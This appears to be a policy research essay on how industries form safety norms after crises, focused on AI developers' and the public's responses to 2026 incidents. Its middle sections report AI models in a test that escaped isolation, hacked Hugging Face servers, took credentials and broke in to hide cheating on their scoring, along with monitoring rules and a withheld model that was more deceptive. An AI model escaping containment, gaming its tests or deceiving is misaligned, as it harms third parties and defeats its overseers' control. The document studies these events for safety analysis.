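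Countries seem to have agreed most easily when the harm crossed borders and could be traced to its source, and when their interests roughly coincided. It also helped if a trusted international body and a workable remedy already existed. Chernobyl met all of these conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff could draft a treaty. The ozone treaty also had a workable remedy, because the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes by then. With COVID-19, governments could not agree on where the virus came from, and an AI accident might be just as hard to trace.

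These conditions come from a handful of well-known crises, so they are open to the same selection problem, and they overlap. They also leave out how one warning can prepare the response to a later one, which scoring each case separately would miss. After Chernobyl frightened nuclear operators around the world, they set up an international association modelled on INPO, including its peer reviews and shared records. Medical research followed a similar course. In 1964 Americans learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. More research hospitals set up review committees in response, but no national law followed. In 1974, after newspapers had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law that led to review boards at every institution with federal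 research funding.

### What separates lasting change from symbolic change

A symbolic change, in which a group adopts the outward form of a stricter rule but carries on much as before, can still benefit an industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after a major crisis in the American chemical industry, an accident at one firm harmed other firms more than it had before, and that this harm decreased once the industry's Responsible Care programme began. So the programme protected the industry's reputation during years when, judging by the evidence on emissions, its members were polluting as much as they otherwise would have.

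One reason, according to King and Lenox, is that chemical companies shared a reputation, which an association can improve by working on public opinion instead of on the chemicals. Fishermen who share a lake, by contrast, suffer directly if they take too many fish. Membership can even hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. Shared reputation therefore explains why companies write a code after a disaster much better than it explains whether they follow it.

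The five cases differ in several other ways:

| Case | Size of the group | Who checked | What a violator could lose | Remedy at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field at first | Colleagues, then local committees | Grants | Containment |
| Nuclear plants | A few dozen companies | Peers, insurers and the NRC | Insurance, the plant, the chief executive's job | Training and better maintenance |
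| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | The firm itself | Membership, in theory | Left to each firm |
| Gene-edited babies | Researchers in many countries | Ethics committees, unevenly | Career, and liberty in China | Not implanting edited embryos |
| NASA | One agency and its contractors | An office that the programme funded | Little | Clear for the joint, less so for the culture |

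Nearly all the conditions in the nuclear industry favoured self-regulation. There were few companies, and most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own areas, so they didn't compete for customers and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. Rees also describes the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that peer pressure worked partly because companies knew the NRC might step in if it failed. The oil spill commission thought drilling companies would find this approach harder to copy, because they are more varied, use technology they want to keep secret and worry about breaking competition law.

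The commission nevertheless took a more favorable view of Responsible Care than King and Lenox did. It cited evidence that executives of leading firms pressured laggards at industry meetings, and concluded that this mattered more than the threat of expulsion. Both views could be right if the pressure was real but focused mostly on preventing accidents. On emissions, though, peer pressure without a credible penalty does not seem to have been enough.

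King and Lenox suggested that the programme lacked "informed outsiders", people who understood the industry well enough to judge it but did not belong to it. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also argues that programmes work better when a third party checks members and when governments or campaigners threaten those who fail. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have outside certification, which allowed a partial test of this argument. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious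 accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

These are the best studies of what happens when a weak code adds one of the parts it lacked, and they are evidence against the idea that inspection alone makes a norm last. An inspector can confirm that a company has the right procedures while its emissions stay the same. INPO's teams, by contrast, watched people operate the plant, and a bad grade had consequences.

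The US Navy has an even stronger record. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine to non-combat causes about once every three years. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, probably because a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Within 54 days the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a system that requires evidence that the hull and the systems for recovering from a flood are sound, and that gives safety staff authority separate from that of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. As of 2011 the Navy had not lost a certified submarine. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been fully certified. Better technology must account for some of the improvement, but the Navy, unlike a trade association, also owned all the submarines, so nobody could get ahead of a rival by skipping an inspection.

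## What AI developers changed after the breaches of 2026

OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems in July 2026. Within 28 days of admitting the breach, OpenAI had paused part of its training, tightened its rules for testing and started monitoring its models much more widely. That was faster than the US Navy, which took 54 days to set up its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, after losing the submarine Thresher. Other AI companies reported breaches of their own, and more than a thousand of their employees asked for a way to slow the industry down.

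Developers can introduce new rules without their norms changing, and they would have made some of these changes without the breaches. They may only have *stated* a norm, by saying publicly what one ought to do. They may have *adopted* it, by acting on it even when that put them at a disadvantage. Or they may *enforce* it, so that anyone who ignores it loses money, a job or colleagues' respect.

### The breaches

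In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software, and turned off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. It had designed the test to keep the models off the internet, but they reached it anyway and looked for ways to cheat on the test. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and copied four private collections of code.

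| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The models' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI repairs before it resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The models enter parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI system |
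| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, traces the break-in to its own models and says so publicly |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July–9 September | Anthropic discloses four incidents, and Meta and Google confirm others |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an upcoming model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces stricter rules and a two-week pause in some training |
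| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports |

Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

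OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach did not affect its customers' data. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also delayed some of its most advanced research. This is far less harm than Bhopal or Three Mile Island caused, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot".

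### Isolating dangerous tests

OpenAI already believed that dangerous tests should run in isolation, but the breach led it to adopt a stricter standard for isolation. Before July, a test could count as isolated if the models had no direct connection to the internet. Now technical controls must also block indirect routes, and the riskiest work must have two separate layers of network protection, so that a single failure doesn't let a model out.

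OpenAI has adopted at least some of these changes, even though they delayed its work. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that much of the work on Astra was still on hold because it did not yet meet the new requirements. Eight days later, OpenAI was still "implementing" the more isolated test environments.

The breach clearly caused the first restrictions. On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, it cut off outside network access for the research environment where the tests had run. The later rules were also a response to Astra, which, as OpenAI itself says, seemed to be unusually good at hacking. But OpenAI reached that conclusion only on 7 August, so Astra's hacking ability can't explain the July restrictions.

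It is harder to say whether engineers' norms have changed. Software enforces most of the new rules, so an engineer who can't connect a test to the internet doesn't have to consider whether colleagues would disapprove of it. A strong norm would lead engineers to object if OpenAI removed the controls to save time, but nothing OpenAI has published shows whether they would.

OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Its investigation found that some had been rewarded in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that they rarely gave up on impossible tasks. OpenAI now wants to reward models for stopping and reporting that a task is broken. Changing the training matters, in addition to closing the hole the models escaped through, because researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar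 incidents as models improve.

All these changes concern practices that OpenAI blamed for the breach, as selective tightening predicts, but the announcements are a weak test of that prediction. OpenAI published the causes and remedies together, and a company is unlikely to announce a remedy for something it doesn't consider a cause. It would also have no reason to tell the public if its engineers had become stricter about something unrelated to the breach, such as punctuality.

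### Stopping when something looks wrong

OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw a model leaving messages for other models and noticed that some were getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that the models were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call still advised that the test could continue. A week later, the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

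This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, but the staff may not have understood what they were seeing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how important the messages were. The norm was too loose if the problem was tolerance, but if it was poor communication, engineers might have had a strict norm and no chance to apply it. OpenAI's report does not settle which it was, because the company was still reviewing how its staff had responded when it published the report.

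The new rule would have made the June decision harder to defend. In June, staff could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Now the most serious alarms alert staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. NASA had no such norm before the Columbia accident.

The alarms come from a system that monitors models' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools such as web browsers. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, which didn't happen in June.

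Before the breach, OpenAI monitored some training runs and most of its internal coding assistants, but not the tests that went wrong. It also says that many of its methods for making models behave well were in development long before the breach. The breach therefore seems to have led OpenAI to extend existing practices to places where it had not thought them necessary. The 30-minute rule is more closely connected to the breach, since it addresses the kind of decision that staff got wrong in June.

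The hardest test of the rule as a professional norm is still to come: whether staff keep following it after repeated false alarms. Most alarms will probably be false, and pausing a large training run is expensive. Staff who have halted several runs for nothing may start to find reasons to dismiss an alarm within half an hour, particularly if their colleagues complain. Companies can order staff to pause, but resentment among colleagues is harder to prevent.

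### Disclosing incidents

OpenAI admitted its role only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, the blogger linch suspects that OpenAI felt forced to come forward. The first admission is therefore weak evidence of a norm that developers volunteer bad news, although OpenAI went public one day after finding the connection. A week later, the company added that its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

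The disclosures that followed are better evidence. Anthropic published its first incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta and Google confirmed theirs within two months. Granovetter's threshold model offers one explanation. A company that admits its AI has hacked someone risks looking uniquely reckless, but that risk shrinks as more of its rivals admit the same. The other companies may also have searched their records because of OpenAI's news and found incidents they would have disclosed anyway. Or they may have worried that the victims would speak first, as Hugging Face had. In all three explanations the breach helped cause the later disclosures, but only the first depends on companies' expectations of each other.

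There is also some evidence that people in the industry thought OpenAI ought to say more. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and "just about everyone in the AI industry" were pressing the company to share what it had learned. This is a journalist's impression, but the public record contains little stronger evidence of such an expectation. OpenAI presented some findings at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report three weeks later. But Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the instructions researchers had given the models, and that Hugging Face's account was more technical.

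Legal exposure could also explain some of this openness, or limit it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week the company published its report, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena did not prompt the report, because OpenAI had already promised one by late July. But the company brought in outside lawyers to help with its response. It must have expected investigators to see much of what it knew eventually, and companies in that position often prefer to give their own account first.

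### Letting outsiders investigate

OpenAI also invited two research groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

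About 700 copies of the models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The review by Wijk and colleagues found that they broke in mostly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers. The review was valuable partly because many people had assumed that the models broke in to steal those answers.

But the researchers investigated the models, not the company. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. So no independent investigator has reported on why staff let the June test continue, the question that bears most directly on norms. The nuclear industry's INPO, by contrast, inspected how people ran the plants.

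Wijk and colleagues also admit that they chose some of their wording partly out of worry that being too harsh might stop AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Any norm of openness that depends on goodwill has this problem, because the companies that disclose most also give their critics the most material. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

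METR later asked companies to go further by tracking such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or faked results. One company has accepted an outside review of one incident, on terms the company largely set. This precedent might become a norm if people began to ask other companies why they had not done the same.

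### Holding back a model that fails its tests

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of such abilities.

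The rule was not new. OpenAI first published the framework behind it in 2023, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes its promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities until safeguards were in place. Astra also took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could therefore have slowed Astra even if its other models had never left their test network.

However, companies don't always keep such promises when they become difficult to keep. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if they became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while careless rivals carried on, the world could become less safe. Six months later OpenAI faced the same temptation but slowed down, at least for one model. The breach may have led it to do so by making the danger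 harder to dismiss, or by making it embarrassing to ignore the framework so soon afterwards. This is only a guess, since it rests on one case of each kind, from two different companies.

A stronger case came in September, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble doing only what it was authorised to do.

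OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company following the stricter form of the norm, in which a release waits for the tests. The breach probably contributed to the decision. The model's faults resemble those in the breach, when models went far outside their assigned task, and OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But GPT-6.1 Astra may have been bad enough to fail the old standard too, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives customers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

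None of this shows what would happen to a company for releasing a model that had failed its tests. Rivals might criticise the company, employees might leave, or everyone might be too busy with their own releases to respond.

### The letter asking for a way to slow down

The letter of 28 July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its main concern was that AI might soon do most AI research itself and improve faster than people could understand or control.

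On the first day, 1,134 people had signed the letter, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI had helped with its wording.

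The breach probably didn't prompt the letter. OpenAI had admitted the breach only a week earlier, and a letter with signers at several competing companies probably took longer than that to organise. The letter doesn't mention the breach, and very few of the 70 comments that signers left do. In one of those, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the escape of OpenAI's models "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the other commenters wrote about the speed of progress, competition between companies or the prospect of AI improving itself. Nicholas Joseph, who leads an important part of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month.

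The idea was also older than the breach. Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, had argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Fortune (2026) noted the report's condition that several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop together. Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic employee, explained his signature by linking to an essay he had written in March. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* linked the letter's concerns to the breach, which may have persuaded more people to sign, but capability gains better explain why the letter existed.

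The letter may still have changed norms, because it showed developers what others in the industry believed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at companies in both China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Yudkowsky describes a public alarm as working in this way, and a list of a thousand names would correct any mistaken beliefs developers had about each other's views better than news of a hacked server would.

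The letter's signers had different views about slowing AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing it deliberately could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, which suggests that some still expected disapproval. The letter is good evidence of a shared belief that the industry should be able to slow down together, but much weaker evidence that developers would think badly of a company that refused to slow down alone.

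### Slowing down in practice

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company later said it was acting on its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough.

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, since its incidents were due to a faulty set-up and its models had not escaped in the way OpenAI's had. But it presented its reasons as an ordinary judgement about its own safety measures. If the industry had a norm of pausing after a breach, Anthropic would probably have used those reasons to justify an exception.

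In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Under these laws, companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

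These are striking requests from the head of an AI company, but they also suggest limited faith in norms. Someone who expected rivals to hold back voluntarily would have less need for a government that could force them to. In the two-lab example, this is the position of a lab that would be careful if it trusted its rival, but doesn't trust it. AI companies have also signed a pledge at the White House, but signing shows only what a company is willing to say in public. The pledge's effect on norms depends on what a company would lose by breaking it.

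Some observers suspect commercial motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic made its June proposal days after filing confidentially to go public, and that sceptics read such warnings as a business strategy. Warning that a product may soon need restraining also advertises its power to investors, and rules that a rich company can afford may keep out poorer ones. But a company about to go public has good reason to avoid delays, so OpenAI's pause is harder to explain this way. OpenAI may have paused to avoid a second, more damaging breach before selling shares, which would be prudent but would not require any change in norms.

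Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Altman wrote on X that the pause would affect only more distant releases and that the company still expected to "ship great new models soon". In November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

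The frequent releases make it hard to argue that a norm against racing has taken hold, though some companies may still have slowed down. A model released in November may have been trained before the breach, and companies might have released even more without it. Grace Atwood of Anthropic, who signed the July letter, had complained that companies react to events with brief, well-intentioned attention to safety and then return to the race.

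If such a norm had any force, it would probably come from employees. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics left OpenAI around this time, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Anthropic also had a resignation in September. Losing staff could make racing less attractive, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and a departure enforces a norm only if managers believe that breaking the norm caused it.

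### What developers think their colleagues ought to do

The best evidence would be a survey that asked AI developers, both before and after July 2026, what they expected of colleagues. Existing surveys of AI researchers provide a baseline for a slightly different question, whether research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority than it does. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 70% thought it should, compared with 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

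Opinion had therefore moved towards caution long before any model entered Hugging Face, so a higher figure today might not be due to the breaches. The question was also about how much attention safety research deserves, and a researcher could want more of it without objecting to a colleague who skipped a safety test. Most respondents had published at academic conferences, while the norms that matter most here are those of engineers at a few companies.

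The July letter reached the relevant people, employees of AI companies, but it can't replace a survey of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By the evening of the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The other 90% or more at each company may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not yet heard of the letter. The higher share at Anthropic might reflect stricter norms there, or just that its chief executive had signed and the company had called for the same thing in June.

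## How the public and lawmakers responded to the breaches of 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026, so there is far more evidence about the public than about developers. The polls measure attitudes rather than norms. Still, opinion mostly did not move sharply after July, though it probably would have if the breaches had made the public much less tolerant of how companies build AI.

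### The same questions before and after July

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Four of the five polls date from September and October, so the results could be a reaction to the breaches, but checking this requires answers to the same question from before and after July.

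Three pollsters each asked a question about AI twice. YouGov, polling for *The Economist*, asked in late May and again in October whether AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of people in March who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and a September release with the same title repeats the question. Ipsos, polling for Reuters, asked in August and September whether AI was having a negative effect on society, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

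| Pollster and view | Earlier result | Later result | Change (points) | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% of adults, 29 May–1 June | 71% of 1,381 registered voters, 2–5 October | +6 | About 5 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good | 55% of 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | 53% of 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | −2 | 4.8 |
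| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | 36%, August | 39% of 1,277 adults, ending 20 September | +3 | About 4 |

If two polls have margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the change between them is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²). Quinnipiac's polls had margins of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so their results could easily differ by up to 4.8 points by chance alone. The other two figures assume that the earlier poll was about as precise as the later one.

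Only the YouGov change exceeds its margin of error, and the comparison is doubtful because the October figure covers registered voters instead of all adults. When YouGov asked a similar question on 9–11 May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, the same share as in October. The earlier version seems to have had no "not sure" option, since its answers add up to 100% without one. Excluding undecided people, the share was 71% in early May, 74% in late May and 76% in October. That could be a slow rise that began before the breaches, or noise.

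Reuters/Ipsos conducted both polls after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show how that news affected opinion. They are more useful for judging the effect of events in September, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The 39% was the highest figure since the pollsters first asked in March, but the three-point rise is within the margin of error.

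### Rises that came before the breaches

Americans had become more pessimistic about AI well before July. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then hardly changed. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise in the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36% to 47%. The article compares whole years, so the rise could have come before July. The increase also only returned the overall share to about its 2023 level of 40%.

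The best evidence on the months just before the breaches comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of about 1,300 people in February and March and a second survey of mostly the same people from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI's admission. Opposition to building data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond the margin of error of about 5 points. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Some opinions about AI can therefore shift by 12 points in four months without a breach causing the change, while others barely move.

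Views on regulation also look much the same before and after July. In the Annenberg surveys, 65% of respondents in the spring and 68% in the summer thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. About two-thirds thought so in an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

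Comparing different pollsters is risky, though. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64% in September. But Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in the September poll. The two questions are too different to show a change in either direction, so the lower September figure isn't evidence that the breaches made Americans more relaxed about AI.

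The breaches may still have had some effect. Opinion might have softened over the summer without them, and every similar country had heard about them, so none could serve as a comparison. But any effect on these attitudes was probably smaller than the change in the year before.

### How many people noticed

The effect may have been small partly because few people were paying attention. On 21–24 August, a month after OpenAI's admission, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. The economy came first with 22%. AI wasn't among the answers listed, so anyone who considered it the biggest problem would have come under "other", which accounted for 7%. This suggests that the breach had not become a national preoccupation, although people can worry about something without ranking it first.

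Engagious, a consultancy that tests campaign messages, held sessions in late July and mid-August in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show how they felt about a speech on AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face breach. The groups were small and don't represent the country, but their unfamiliarity with the breach is further evidence that it probably didn't change what the wider public expected of AI developers.

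More people seem to have noticed the later calls by major AI companies for a slowdown. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed that news. Respondents may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but executives asking for restraint on their own products may also be more memorable than a technical report about servers.

In October's ABC poll, 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk to jobs and 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction. The breaches could have contributed to the concern about hacking, but there is no way to tell without earlier results for the same question, and people were familiar with hacking long before the breaches.

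Those who did hear about the breaches may also have drawn a different lesson from the one AI researchers drew. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who thinks the main danger is criminals with AI might care more about whether companies screen their customers than about how they isolate their tests.

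### Which warnings persuade people

Before the breaches, campaigners had reason to think that warnings of catastrophe didn't work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

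Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Parents could imagine a teenager's death much more easily than the end of humanity, and the researchers note that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots spread.

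This method ranks messages against each other, so the message that ranks last may still persuade people when they hear it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. Their explanation based on fear of death draws on terror management theory, whose main findings are disputed.

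In July, Engagious's speech cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the speech instead used the Hugging Face breach as an example, and both liberals and conservatives found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Many participants were horrified, and some brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

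This is the clearest sign that the breaches could change minds, but the comparison isn't a proper experiment. The August speech also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a weak argument that AI makes people dumber was replaced with the argument that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious wanted a persuasive case for regulation, and nobody checked whether participants were still worried a month later. Support for specific rules hadn't depended on the story, since the July groups had backed the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

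Support for restraint also depends on how pollsters describe it. On 16–18 September, CBS News and YouGov found that 55% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop development. A week later, Quinnipiac found that 77% supported slowing or stopping powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". The CBS question gave no reason or end date. Other differences between the polls may explain part of the 22-point gap, but it is far larger than any change between spring and autumn. This suggests that people more readily support a pause with a clear purpose than a general slowdown.

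### Disapproval with few penalties

A public norm can constrain developers only if they expect people to treat them worse for breaking it. Polls show widespread distrust of AI companies, but it was common before the breaches too. In September, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. The questions differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure a change in trust.

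People also protested outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, and a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs before a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. Protests show that some people disapprove strongly enough to act, but these two are weak evidence of a wider stigma, and the demonstrators may have had other complaints, such as lost jobs.

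Evidence of a consumer boycott is lacking, and one would probably be difficult, because people who find a product useful may keep using it even if they disapprove of its maker. In the ABC poll, 57% of people thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. A fall in use would not prove a boycott, because use was already falling before OpenAI's admission. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month had risen from 16% to 21%, while the share who used it almost every day had fallen from 22% to 16%.

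The November midterm elections came closer to a penalty. Drawing on Politico's reporting, the Israeli news site ynet reports in *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) that groups favouring AI regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's supporters. No Democratic election advertisement had mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024. In this campaign, 659 did, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. In exit polls, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or decisive factor.

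ynet names the Hugging Face breach as one cause of public alarm, but credits the campaign's success to everyday concerns such as jobs, children's safety and, above all, data centres. A voter who objects to a noisy building full of servers is punishing a company for where it builds, and may have no opinion about how it tests its models. The combined figure of 56% doesn't separate the two. If anything, the public seems to have enforced a norm about being a good neighbour more than one about safe AI development.

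### A widening party gap

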